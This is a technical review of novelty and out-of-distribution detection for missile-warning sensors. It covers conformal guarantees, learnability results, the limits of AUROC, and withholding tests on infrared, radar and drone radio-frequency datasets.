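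A very low false-unknown rate also requires a lot of data. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector allowed to flag at most one in 100,000 known events needs at least 99,999 calibration events. With fewer, no p-value would be low enough for it to output "unknown." At 6,500 tracks a month, the Space Force would collect enough in about 15 months. But nearly all of those tracks are false alarms, and the guarantee limits only the average error rate across all tracks. If real launches make up one track in 1,200, the detector could wrongly flag 1.2% of familiar launches and still stay within the overall limit. Calibrating on launches alone would fix this, but collecting enough would take more than 1,600 years at five real events a month. At Hayes's higher figure of 20 launches a shift, with three shifts a day, it would still take about four and a half years.

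Setting a limit for each missile type is harder still. Suppose the detector compares a new event with every type separately and outputs "unknown" only if p is 1% or less for all of them. If one type has only 12 calibration events, the p-value for that type can never be below 1/13, or 7.7%, so the detector can never output "unknown".

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Bates and colleagues give a formula for how far the actual rate for any one set can differ from that average. With exactly 99,999 calibration events, there is a 37% chance that the actual false-unknown rate is above one in 100,000 and a 14% chance that it is above two in 100,000. To be 95% sure of staying below the one-in-100,000 limit, the engineers would need about 300,000 events.

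Sharing one calibration set also causes trouble if analysts pool many p-values, for instance to check whether a month's tracks include anything new, because an unlucky set distorts all of the p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values, a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm becomes 20.5% when three times as many events are tested as are in the calibration set, and they provide a correction.

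None of this limits the share of novel events a detector misses. A detector that gave every event a random score would still satisfy the conformal guarantee. At the 1% level, it would flag 1% of known events and miss 99% of novel ones.

### When novel events can be detected

Fang, Li and colleagues extended their 2022 conference paper, "Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?", in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They consider a family of possible situations, each with its own known and novel events, and a training procedure that receives only the known events. Detection is learnable for that family if a single procedure produces detectors whose performance approaches that of the best available detector in every situation as the training data grow.

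Detection is not learnable if the family includes every possible situation. Suppose all recorded launches burned for 110 to 190 seconds, and the next new rocket might burn for either 150 seconds or 300. The training data are the same in both cases, so the procedure produces the same detector. If that detector flags burns of around 150 seconds, it can catch the first rocket, but if the second appears instead, it will have flagged familiar launches unnecessarily. No detector is close to the best in both cases.

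The difficulty here is that known and novel launches can overlap, producing the same reading. Fang and colleagues therefore studied families without overlap and found that detection can still be impossible. Their proof covers classes of detectors with a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the detectors can divide into "known" and "unknown" in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. The proof also assumes that the detectors can accept infinitely many readings as known, and that for any reading, some detector in the class rejects it.

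Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a lack of overlap between known and novel events does not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart, even with no restriction on the detector. They also disproved a more hopeful conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any archive of launches has gaps, and a novel event could lie in any of them. If a share α of events is novel, no procedure can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every situation without overlap. For α = 1%, that limit is 0.99%, only slightly below the 1% error rate of a detector that calls every event known.

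Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable under certain conditions. One result applies when known and novel events do not overlap, the number of possible readings is finite, and the detector is flexible enough. Digital sensors do produce a finite number of readings, but this helps little in practice because a brightness curve with 100 samples and 4,096 levels per sample has about 10³⁶¹ possible values. A second result applies when there is a limited number of known-event distributions and one detector can be close to the best for known events and for every permitted kind of novel event at once. Engineers cannot check whether such a detector exists without specifying what the novel events might be.

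The most useful assumption is that every novel event differs from every known one by more than some distance τ. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector accepts an event as known only if it lies within τ of a stored example. Under this assumption, it never misses a novel event, and its false-unknown rate falls towards zero as the archive grows. If known events also occupy a region of limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need.

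The number of examples needed may be enormous. If τ is 10 seconds, four well-placed examples cover burn times from 110 to 190 seconds. With 20 features that each need four positions, covering every combination takes 4²⁰ examples, or about a trillion. Real launches occupy far fewer combinations because their features are related. The weaker part of the argument is the assumption of a fixed gap between known and novel events. It is reasonable for far novelty, but a country that modifies an existing missile may change very little that a sensor can measure. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a fixed gap if known and novel events don't overlap and the density of either changes gradually enough, which keeps most novel events away from most known ones, but this too is an assumption about missiles nobody has seen.

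Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to guarantee a minimum detection rate by using unlabelled data that already contain some novel events. If engineers know what share α of the mixture is novel, they can subtract the known events' scores and estimate how the novel ones score:

F_novel = (F_mixture − (1 − α) × F_known) / α

Here F is the fraction of events that score below a given value. The engineers then choose a cut-off that most novel events exceed. The guarantee requires only an upper limit on α, but overestimating α raises the false-unknown rate. In tests on six standard datasets, overestimates of up to one percentage point raised it by between 1 and 34 points.

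Small values of α also require a lot of data. Suppose novel events make up 1% of the mixture, and engineers want to be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of them. If they set the cut-off to catch 95% and leave five percentage points for estimation error, the formula requires about 35 million events in the mixture and as many known events. Collecting 35 million events at 6,500 tracks a month would take over 400 years. Liu and colleagues found that their formula requires more data than necessary, but their detector still missed its target in simulations. With novel events at 1% and a target of catching 98% of them, it caught 93% with 10,000 events in each set and 71% with 100.

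The guarantee also requires future novel events to come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. Liu and colleagues say this makes it unsuitable for adversarial settings. A country designing its next missile has no reason to keep to that distribution and may have good reasons to depart from it.

### AUROC and the error rates at a cut-off

Since no theorem limits the missed-novelty rate without such assumptions, developers estimate it on test data. They usually summarize performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of novel events caught against the false-unknown rate at every possible cut-off. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel event scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen known one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

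Another common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, but researchers define it in two ways, so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Liu and colleagues set the cut-off to catch 95% of novel events and report the share of known events flagged, called the false-unknown rate. Others set the cut-off to accept 95% of known events and report the share of novel events also accepted, called the missed-novelty rate.

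A detector can have a high overall AUROC and still be useless for flagging near-novel events. In an invented example, a system receives 6,500 known events a month, and a detector gives each event an unfamiliarity score. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 for known events, 1 for near-novel events and 5 for far-novel events. The AUROC is 0.76 for near novelty and above 0.999 for far novelty. If nine in ten novel events in the test set are far-novel, the overall AUROC is 0.976.

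| How engineers set the cut-off | Known events flagged per month | Far-novel events missed | Near-novel events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of near-novel events | 4,800 | almost none | 5% |
| Catch 95% of all novel events | 1,030 | almost none | 50% |
| Flag 5% of known events | 325 | 0.04% | 74% |
| Flag 0.1% of known events | 6 or 7 | 3% | 98% |
| Flag 1 in 100,000 known events | about 1 every 15 months | 23% | 99.9% |

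At the cut-off that catches 95% of all novel events, the detector misses half of the near-novel ones. The overall rate can still reach 95% because near-novel events are only a tenth of the test set. Catching 95% of the near-novel events would mean a false flag about every nine minutes, while a cut-off that produces only a few false flags a month misses almost all near-novel events. AUROC does not show this because it covers the whole range of cut-offs, most of which would be unusable in a warning centre. It also does not reflect how many known events arrive for each novel one.

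### Do common methods answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that such failures are built into detectors based on ordinary classifiers. A crew wants to know whether an event comes from outside the known classes, but these detectors' scores measure other things. A distance score measures how unusual the event's features are, and an uncertainty score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give it.

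In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training did not require the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, and a distance score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With cut-offs that accepted 95% of known images, scores based on the logits missed more than 60% of novel images on average. Ambiguity also caused the opposite error, because known images that fitted several labels were hard to distinguish from novel ones, with an AUROC of around 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar overlap between novel images and known images that a classifier has mislabelled with low confidence.

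Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features by training a simple classifier on both known and novel images. A real detector would not have the novel ones. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups, so no score based on the same features could either. Larger networks did better, but the largest still had an unavoidable error of more than 5% on a difficult test. Ordinary distance scores did worse than the oracle partly because they included irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful features with hindsight raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best features for one kind of novelty could be poor for another.

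This complicates the case for adding physical measurements to a distance score. In the earlier three-feature example, the launch with the unusual acceleration had a distance of 6.0, above the 1% cut-off of 3.4. If engineers add 97 features on which this launch has normal values, small random differences add up for every event, so the cut-off rises to about 11.7. The launch's typical distance rises only to about 11.5, so the detector would miss it roughly 60% of the time. Using a few carefully chosen measurements would probably work better than using everything the sensor records.

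Li and colleagues also tested an added "unseen" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice. A network trained to be uncertain about example outliers lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when known classes looked different from before. This is a serious drawback for a warning system about to change satellites, because known events may look different to the new sensors.

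Researchers often detect novelty by measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, although novel events remain just as possible. Yet *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports that epistemic uncertainty separated known from novel objects in laser-scanner data better than total predictive uncertainty did. Both can be true, because a measure can help on one dataset and still offer no guarantee.

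The closest thing to a direct reply is *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), though Balachandran calls his results complementary. He shows that some apparent failures come from badly built tests, which developers can fix. But after fixing his own tests, he found much the same gap as Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled novel examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap.

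Li and colleagues argue convincingly that these scores cannot be relied on to catch novel events. The logit scores still do better than chance, missing a little over 60% of novel images at a 5% false-unknown rate, where a random score would miss 95%. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on many benchmarks because the known and novel data there happen to be well separated.

### Withholding known classes as a test

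In practice, developers have to estimate the missed-novelty rate by withholding known classes from training, and the result depends on which classes they withhold.

Balachandran withheld each of four classes of scanned documents in turn, retraining a network five times for each. The detector he examined had an average AUROC ranging from 0.818 when scientific papers were withheld to 0.911 when memos were. In a second test, which used newsgroup posts, every detector scored only between 0.51 and 0.60 when the withheld class was a group about Macintosh hardware. Withholding a missile with close relatives in the training data would probably produce similarly low scores. If developers withheld the whole family instead, the detector might do much better. Both results would be valid, but they would measure detection at different distances from the training classes.

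The withheld class also has to be absent from the data used at every stage. Balachandran first left memos in the data used to train the network and set up the detector. The detector correctly treated memos as familiar, but the test counted this as an error, so the AUROC for memos was 0.326, worse than chance. When he removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. For missile warning, developers would also have to check for the withheld missile under other labels, in unlabelled tracks, and in simulations based on it.

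Thousands of recordings of each missile do not make up for a small number of missile types. If developers withhold ten types in turn, they have only ten examples of how the detector handles a new type. If the next new type were exchangeable with those ten, the ranking argument used for the conformal p-value would still give about a one in 11 chance that it was harder to detect than any of them. The real risk could be higher, because the missile's designers may be trying to make it look like something else. An average over the ten types would also hide the worst cases, so developers should report the missed-novelty rate for each withheld type, at a cut-off that the warning centre could use.

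## Tests on infrared imagery

Researchers have run withholding tests on infrared data, mostly with pictures of military vehicles.

*An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (Scherreik and Rigling, 2015) compares three forms of the support vector machine, a classifier that divides feature space with a boundary. The tests used forward-looking infrared, which records the heat of objects ahead of an aircraft or vehicle. The images showed wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and one or more of these classes were withheld from training. The ordinary support vector machine always picks a known class. The "1-vs-set machine" adds a second boundary parallel to the first and rejects whatever lies beyond it, which reduces the open space assigned to a class. The third form rejects an input when no class reaches a minimum probability set from the data. Withholding every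 tank tests whether a classifier rejects objects fairly different from those it was trained on, but shows little about whether one trained on several tank models would reject a new model.

d'Acremont, Baussard and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting unseen targets during inference in infrared imaging*, started from a network that was already trained, as an organisation with a working system would have to. They added two kinds of novelty detector. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the known examples. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the known examples are around an input with how crowded they are around its neighbours, so an input in an unusually sparse spot counts as new. They tested both on unseen targets and on inputs altered to fool the network. Their images came from SENSIAC, an older name for the US Army collection now known as DSIAC. The two more detailed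 studies below use the same collection, so much of the public evidence comes from one set of vehicles and cameras.

### SCOUR

In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (2025), Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues added an unknown output to an existing classifier without retraining it. They tested the method on mid-wave infrared images, in which hot engines and exhaust stand out.

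SCOUR uses two networks trained on the same images of known vehicles. One is an ordinary classifier. The other, the detector, learns to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Nothing forces the detector's outputs to sum to 1, so an unfamiliar vehicle can score low for every class. Neither network needs examples of unknown vehicles, which suits missile warning. The method then works as follows:

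1. For each known class, find the average and the standard deviation of the detector's output on validation images of that class.
2. For a new image, express each detector output as a number of standard deviations above or below the class average.
3. Multiply this number by the classifier's probability for the class.
4. If the largest product reaches a cut-off T, output that class. Otherwise output "unknown".

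Suppose the detector's output for one vehicle type averages 0.90 on genuine examples, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A genuine vehicle that gets 0.92 from the detector is 0.4 standard deviations above the average. If it gets 97% from the classifier, the product is 0.4 × 0.97, or about 0.39. An unfamiliar vehicle that gets 0.60 is 6 standard deviations below the average, so with the same 97% its product is −6 × 0.97, or about −5.8. A cut-off of −2 would separate the two vehicles.

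But step 4, as published, takes the largest product over all the classes. If the unfamiliar vehicle's remaining 3% belongs to a second class, whose detector output is 16 standard deviations below average, the product for that class is −0.48. This is above the cut-off, so the vehicle gets the label of a class the classifier had almost ruled out. The same can happen to a vehicle from a known class if its score is slightly below average. The software may handle this differently, but engineers who adapt SCOUR should probably test only the classifier's top class.

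Cuellar and colleagues shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and divided the 11 DSIAC classes into known and withheld classes in three ways. The mixed split had seven known military types and withheld a pickup truck, an SUV, the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. The other two splits used either the five tracked vehicles or the six wheeled ones (counting a towed gun) as the known classes and withheld the rest. The rival methods were a carefully trained ordinary classifier ("Good Classifier"); CAC, which trains each class to form a tight cluster; and ARPL + CS, which trains with generated confusing examples. Accuracy in the table covers known vehicles only.

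| Method | Mixed split: accuracy, AUROC | Tracked known, wheeled withheld | Wheeled known, tracked withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUR | 82.9%, 0.897 | 78.7%, 0.79 | 69.9%, 0.87 |
| SCOUR with a ResNet-18 network | 83.8%, 0.822 | not reported | not reported |
| Good Classifier | 79.9%, 0.796 | 78.3%, 0.53 | 75.9%, 0.80 |
| CAC | 81.8%, 0.76 | 76.1%, 0.67 | 79.6%, 0.53 |
| ARPL + CS | 57.6%, 0.56 | 27.8%, 0.61 | 55.1%, 0.45 |

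SCOUR has the highest AUROC in every split, but the comparison is less convincing than it looks. ARPL + CS identified only 27.8% of known tracked vehicles correctly, and random guessing among five classes would give 20%, so it had barely learned the task. SCOUR's classifier was less accurate than two of its rivals when the known classes were wheeled vehicles. The researchers also report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but each rival's accuracy and AUROC there have the same digits (78.13% and 0.7813, for instance), which looks like a copying error.

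Cuellar and colleagues leave the choice of T to the user and give no pair of error rates at a fixed cut-off. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejects 5% of known vehicles would miss roughly 44% of the withheld ones in the mixed split, 52% with wheeled vehicles known and 69% with tracked vehicles known. The researchers use "false alarm" to mean an unknown vehicle accepted as known, but a warning crew could easily take it to mean the opposite.

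These splits do not cleanly separate near from far novelty. The mixed split withholds two civilian vehicles, which are unlike the military types in training, and two tracked weapons, which are more similar to those types. A single AUROC covers all four, so readers cannot tell whether the pickup was easier to reject than the T-72.

The other two splits are more informative because they use the same two groups of vehicles, tracked and wheeled, with the roles reversed. The resemblance between the groups is the same in both splits, yet the Good Classifier's AUROC was 0.53 in one and 0.80 in the other, probably because the network learns different features from each training set. For missile warning, this means that a detector's ability to distinguish a new missile from an old one depends on more than how closely the two resemble each other.

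The larger ResNet-18 network was slightly better at identifying known vehicles but worse at rejecting withheld ones, contrary to the general pattern that Vaze and colleagues found. A warning organisation that installs a more accurate classifier should therefore repeat the withholding tests.

### Rejection at longer range

*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) tested how rejection changes with distance. The method adds a "category-aware binary classifier" to an ordinary classifier. This is a set of yes-or-no classifiers, one for each known type, which decide, for example, whether a vehicle is a T-72. Each training image updates only the classifier for the correct type and the wrong-type classifier that gives the image the highest "yes" score, because training on every wrong type would bias them all towards "no". In use, the ordinary classifier proposes a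 type and the matching yes-or-no classifier checks it. If the check scores below 0.9, the output is "unknown".

They used eight DSIAC vehicle types, with five known and three withheld, and repeated the test with three random choices of which to withhold. These are the AUROCs on thermal images:

| Method | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | All three ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.861 | 0.920 |
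| OpenMax | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.908 |
| Category-aware binary classifier | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.875 | 0.929 |

All three methods did worse at 3 km, which Safaei and colleagues attribute to the smaller image of the target. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the fall from 0.963 to 0.875 means that the share of withheld vehicles missed at a 5% false-unknown rate rises from about 19% to about 51%. At 3 km, the new method led OpenMax by only 0.005, and its results had a standard deviation of 0.086, so the choice of vehicles mattered far more than the choice of method.

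With "unknown" counted as a sixth class, the new method correctly classified 86.4% of thermal images from all ranges, and OpenMax 81.4%. This accuracy measure combines three kinds of mistake (confusing two known types, rejecting a known type and accepting an unknown one), so it gives neither the false-unknown rate nor the missed-novelty rate.

The plain softmax score does surprisingly well here, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.95. In the SCOUR tests, the Good Classifier, which also uses a simple score from an ordinary classifier, reached only 0.53 to 0.80 on images from the same collection. The two teams used different image sizes, networks and known classes, any of which could explain the gap. Neither team says whether frames from the same recording appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, these near-copies would make the known vehicles look easier to recognise than they would be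 in use.

### From vehicles to plumes

The DSIAC infrared camera spreads a 3.4-degree view over 640 pixels. Each pixel covers about 9 cm at 1 km and 28 cm at 3 km, so a seven-metre tank spans roughly 75 and 25 pixels respectively. A classifier can use the outline of the turret, the position of the hot engine and the shape of the wheels. By contrast, a missile plume seen from a geostationary satellite, nearly 36,000 km up, is little more than a point.

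A large plume is still very bright. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models the plume of an intercontinental missile seen from that height and finds a signal about 780,000 times the sensor noise, compared with only 7.8 times for the airframe of an SR-71, a fast reconnaissance aircraft. Clouds and a bright background would make the plume harder to see than this calculation implies, but the difficulty with a big missile is identifying it. Safaei and colleagues' results at 3 km therefore cannot be extrapolated to orbit. The vehicles in their images were losing their visible shape, whereas a satellite never sees a plume's shape. A satellite can also track how the brightness changes over a burn, which their single images could not show.

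Research on point-like infrared targets uses this kind of data more directly, but it aims to tell known types apart. *Res-LK-SLR* (2024) classifies point targets from their infrared brightness over time. Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Research on infrared point target recognition method*, distinguish rocket exhausts of different temperatures in simulated images from an early-warning satellite. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Research on the infrared point targets recognition method based on model*, reached 64.6% to 79.2% accuracy on simulated point sources and needed about six to eight seconds for each. A classifier that confuses known types this often will probably also have trouble recognising a similar new type as unknown.

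SCOUR and the category-aware binary classifier both work on whatever features a network has learned, so engineers could attach either to a network that reads brightness curves. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) applied the category-aware classifier to satellite images of ships. It identified unfamiliar images better than OpenMax did, though these were optical images in which the ships had visible shapes.

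The error rates, cut-offs and method rankings from the vehicle tests do not transfer to missile warning. The tests also leave out two stages of a warning system's work. First, Safaei and colleagues cropped each vehicle using a position supplied with the dataset, so an unknown vehicle always reached the classifier. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a working object detector may ignore an unknown object entirely instead of mislabelling it. Second, a launch unfolds over minutes, so a detector might output "unknown" after ten seconds and a familiar label after 60, or the reverse. Tests on still images cannot measure how often that happens.

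SCOUR and the category-aware classifier also don't indicate whether a rejected event is ambiguous or novel. Tadros describes a way to do so in *Statistical background modeling and applications in remote sensing*, a thesis that also covers detecting hot spots from satellites. A network learns to represent each known class as a bell-shaped cluster, and a statistical test checks whether a new input fits each cluster. An input that fits none of them is classed as novel, and one that fits more than one is classed as ambiguous.

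### Rockets and fireballs seen by weather satellites

Public data from American GOES weather satellites are closer to what a warning satellite records. CIMSS, a satellite-research institute at the University of Wisconsin, explains in *How Small of a Rocket Signature can GOES "see"?* that a large rocket often shows up in all 16 bands of the satellites' main imager. A small rocket may be about ten times dimmer. The imager scans an area of special interest every 30 or 60 seconds, so a three-minute burn yields at most about six readings, which is enough to show that a rocket flew but hardly enough to trace its brightness curve.

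In August 2026 a satellite imager recorded a Falcon Heavy launch as a cluster of hot pixels. CIMSS's *Satellite signatures of the Roman Space Telescope launch* reports a separate signature later, when the two side boosters relit their engines to fly back to the launch site. A detector trained only on rockets that discard their boosters would have no class for those burns. Reusable rockets could therefore provide real novel events for a public test, although the number of launches would limit it.

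The closest stand-in with a lot of data comes from the Geostationary Lightning Mapper on the same satellites. It takes 500 frames a second in a narrow near-infrared band and also detects fireballs (bright meteors). *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (Smith, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes how to find fireballs from their brightness and motion. A fireball usually brightens gradually, peaks late and fades fast, and its track is straight. Lightning flickers irregularly. Sunlight glinting off water can brighten and fade smoothly, but its track wanders.

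Their first detector used hand-written filters. It produced nearly 65,000 detections across two satellites in about 13 months, but only 1.6% on one satellite and 1.3% on the other matched fireballs in the team's catalogue. After more than a year of manual checks, the team had about 650 confirmed fireballs per satellite for training a new classifier. With a confidence cut-off of 0.6, the classifier produced about five detections a day. Catalogued fireballs made up 45.9% of its detections on one satellite and 41.2% on the other, and it found 74.0% and 72.4% of the fireballs in the catalogue, respectively. Smith later said, in a NASA article republished by SciTechDaily, that four out of five detections were real.

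The classifier had fireballs in its training data, so this doesn't test an unknown output, but it gives a realistic idea of how rare a novel event might be. The GOES-16 data contained about 50 million clusters of light pulses over the training period. If a detector that knew only lightning and glint had wrongly flagged 1% of them as unknown, people would have had 500,000 flags to check for some 650 confirmed fireballs. The trained classifier wrongly flagged only one or two clusters in 100,000 because it had learned what fireballs look like. A detector would not have that advantage with an unfamiliar missile. Tests of unknown outputs should measure performance on the full test distribution, as *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) does for wildfires, which are also rare in mid-wave images taken from orbit.

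Many of the false detections that people rejected also had causes other than lightning. On GOES-16 they clustered near the equator and around large solar power plants, probably because of glint, and on GOES-17 a group of faulty pixels produced many of them. A missile-warning satellite's "unknown" output could similarly flag reflections and sensor faults for a crew much more often than new weapons.

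The lightning mapper also shows how software designed for known events can damage the record of new ones. The satellite sends down only pixels that exceed a threshold, and its background correction can discard much of a fireball's light. The standard software then groups pulses in a way designed for lightning, so Smith and colleagues had to regroup them. They think ground processing may remove some fireballs entirely, in which case no classifier that runs afterward could flag them.

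When both satellites detect an event, the team can also estimate its altitude. The standard software assumes lightning occurs at about 10 km, while fireballs usually glow well above 30 km. Much like the acceleration measurement in the earlier example, this physical check does not depend on the classifier. It may also influence reviewers. The catalogue contains unusually many fireballs in the area both satellites cover, and Smith and colleagues suspect that reviewers were too ready to accept events there as fireballs.

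Researchers could use lightning mapper data to test an unknown output directly by training a detector on lightning and glint, withholding all fireballs from training, and reporting both error rates with events in their natural proportions. There appears to be no published test like this. Even a good result would apply mainly to brief flashes, like those the Vela satellites watched for as signs of nuclear explosions. A fireball usually lasts a fraction of a second, while a missile's motor burns for minutes, so the test would show little about how a detector handles a plume that changes during the burn.

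## Tests on radar and radio signals

Unlike an infrared image, radar measures distance and speed directly, but an object's echo can change greatly with the viewing angle. A detector for a warning radar therefore has to handle unfamiliar echoes both from new objects and from known objects at unfamiliar angles. Public tests have mostly measured how detectors handle new objects.

### Three kinds of data

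A synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) on an aircraft or satellite combines the echoes it collects along its path into an image of the ground. The image shows a vehicle's size and outline, much as a thermal image does.

Range profiles and Doppler signatures describe moving objects. A range profile records how strongly an object reflects from successive slices of distance along the radar's line of sight. The thickness of a slice is the speed of light divided by twice the signal's bandwidth. A 50 MHz signal gives 3 m slices, while a 1 MHz signal gives 150 m slices, so a whole missile fits in one. Doppler shifts show how fast the object is approaching or receding, and smaller shifts, called micro-Doppler, come from spinning or wobbling.

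Intercepted radio signals, such as those between a drone and its pilot, come from a transmitter on the object or its controller. They are the least like a warning radar's data, because the radar detects echoes of its own transmissions.

Radar data on moving objects come closest to missile-warning data. *Ballistic Missile Warhead Recognition based on Micro-Doppler Frequency*, by Sun, Liu and Xue, lists what a ground radar can measure while a missile coasts through space: its track, how strongly it reflects the signal, how it changes the signal's polarisation, and images of its main reflecting points. These measurements can separate warheads from light decoys, satellites and debris, but heavy decoys are harder to distinguish. The nearest match to an ordinary warning track is probably a short series of narrow-band echoes, the data used in *基于MGMD空间的窄带雷达空中目标识别方法* (2025), a Chinese study of aerial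 targets. It notes at the outset that narrow-band radars recognise targets poorly from short observations and that decoys easily interfere. The more detailed open-set results come from radars with finer resolution.

### Vehicles in radar images

Many open-set tests on SAR images use MSTAR, a public American collection of ten vehicle types at a resolution of 0.3 m. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes a test with seven known types and three withheld ones, the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72. The known types included the BTR-60 and the T-62, which are older vehicles related to the BTR-70 and the T-72. This makes it a fairer test of whether a detector can flag new types that resemble known ones than withholding every tank would be.

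The comparison included OpenMax, the largest-logit score and the category-aware binary classifier from the infrared tests. All the methods did worse when the test included vehicles withheld from training. Methods that classified known vehicles more accurately also tended to reject new ones better. Vaze and colleagues had found the same with photographs, but the SCOUR test with a larger network showed the opposite.

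Overall accuracy can be a poor measure of how well a network flags unknown vehicles. When researchers withheld only the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun from the MSTAR training data, an ordinary network that could not output "unknown" still scored 87.5%, because only about one test image in ten showed the ZSU-23-4. Training with artificial outliers, made by blending known vehicles, led the network to recognise 45% of the ZSU-23-4 images as unknown. Training each known class to form a tighter cluster raised this to 77%. Yet overall accuracy rose only from 86.5% to 87.7%, because the network made more mistakes on known vehicles. Using the original nine-class network to guide the training recovered some of the lost accuracy on known vehicles and brought overall accuracy to 90.3%.

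### Range profiles of aircraft, a cruise missile and a decoy

The strongest recent test on moving objects uses very few examples of each known class, which suits missile types that a radar has rarely seen. In *A Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition Method for Radar Target HRRP*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated range profiles of 15 aerial targets, using 3 m slices. They trained a network on many examples of eight aircraft and kept seven other targets for the test: an F-16 fighter, an EA-37B electronic-warfare aircraft, an An-71 early-warning aircraft, a B-52 bomber, a KC-46 tanker, a BGM-109 cruise missile and an AN/ALE-50 towed decoy. In each trial, the network received five or ten example profiles for each of five of these targets, which counted as known, and the other two were novel.

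The method works as follows:

1. Convert the example profiles of each known class into features and average them to find the class centre, with a correction that takes the other classes into account.
2. Draw a sphere around each centre, with a radius that takes in most of that class's examples.
3. For a new profile, subtract each sphere's radius from the distance to its centre and keep the smallest result.
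4. If that result reaches a cut-off, output "unknown". Otherwise choose the class with the nearest centre.

The score of a profile with features f is the smallest value of d(f, p) − R over the known classes, where d(f, p) is the distance from f to the class centre p, and R is the class radius. A profile 3.1 units from the centre of a class with radius 2.0 scores 1.1 for that class. During training, the method also pushes the spheres apart and gives extra weight to examples near a boundary.

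Xu and colleagues compared it with four other methods. PN-SVDD also encloses known examples in a sphere, PEELER and GEL train with stand-ins for unknown classes, and SnaTCHer measures how an example changes under a transformation. The results below use ten examples per known class. "Missed" is the missed-novelty rate at a cut-off that accepts 95% of known profiles.

| Method | Arbitrary pair withheld: AUROC | Missed | Missile and decoy withheld: AUROC | Missed |
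|---|---|---|---|---|
| PN-SVDD | 0.592 | 77.5% | 0.559 | 70.1% |
| PEELER | 0.699 | 63.1% | 0.256 | 96.3% |
| SnaTCHer | 0.802 | 46.6% | 0.760 | 33.5% |
| GEL | 0.630 | 61.7% | 0.920 | 10.8% |
| New method | 0.931 | 22.9% | 0.956 | 6.8% |

PEELER's 0.256 is far worse than chance. Its scores partly separated the missile and decoy from the aircraft, but in the wrong direction, with the novel objects scoring as more familiar than the known ones. A crew relying on these scores would have had more reason to trust a label on the cruise missile than one on a bomber.

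Xu and colleagues chose the missile and decoy as the difficult case because both can resemble the F-16 from some angles. But the new method and GEL did better on this pair than on the arbitrary pair, whose members the researchers do not name. Size may explain this, since the missile is 6 m long and the decoy 2 m, while the other four known aircraft are 23 to 49 m long. The pair is therefore close to one known class and far from the rest. A slightly altered tanker might well be harder to reject as unknown.

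The number of examples also mattered. With five per class instead of ten, the new method missed 19.2% of the missile and decoy profiles, compared with 12.6% for GEL. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as the best in both tests. Processing time should not be an obstacle, since the trained network took 2.2 milliseconds per profile on a small embedded chip.

### Drone radio signals

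In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used real signals from 24 types of drone and flight controller, plus background with no drone present. They trained on 20 classes, including the background, and withheld five: the DJI Phantom 3, the VBar, two Futaba controllers and the Skydroid T10. The known classes included the Phantom 4 Pro and the Skydroid T12, so some of the withheld classes were close to known ones, at least by product line.

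Their detector extends OpenMax with generated outliers. A generator imitates the known signals, and the researchers keep the imitations that the trained classifier mislabels, since these probably lie near the boundaries between classes. They then retrain only the classifier's final layer, with these imitations as an "unknown" class, and apply OpenMax.

| Method | Known signals given the right label | Novel signals rejected |
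|---|---|---|
| New method | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Same network with ordinary OpenMax | 95.2% | 93.8% |
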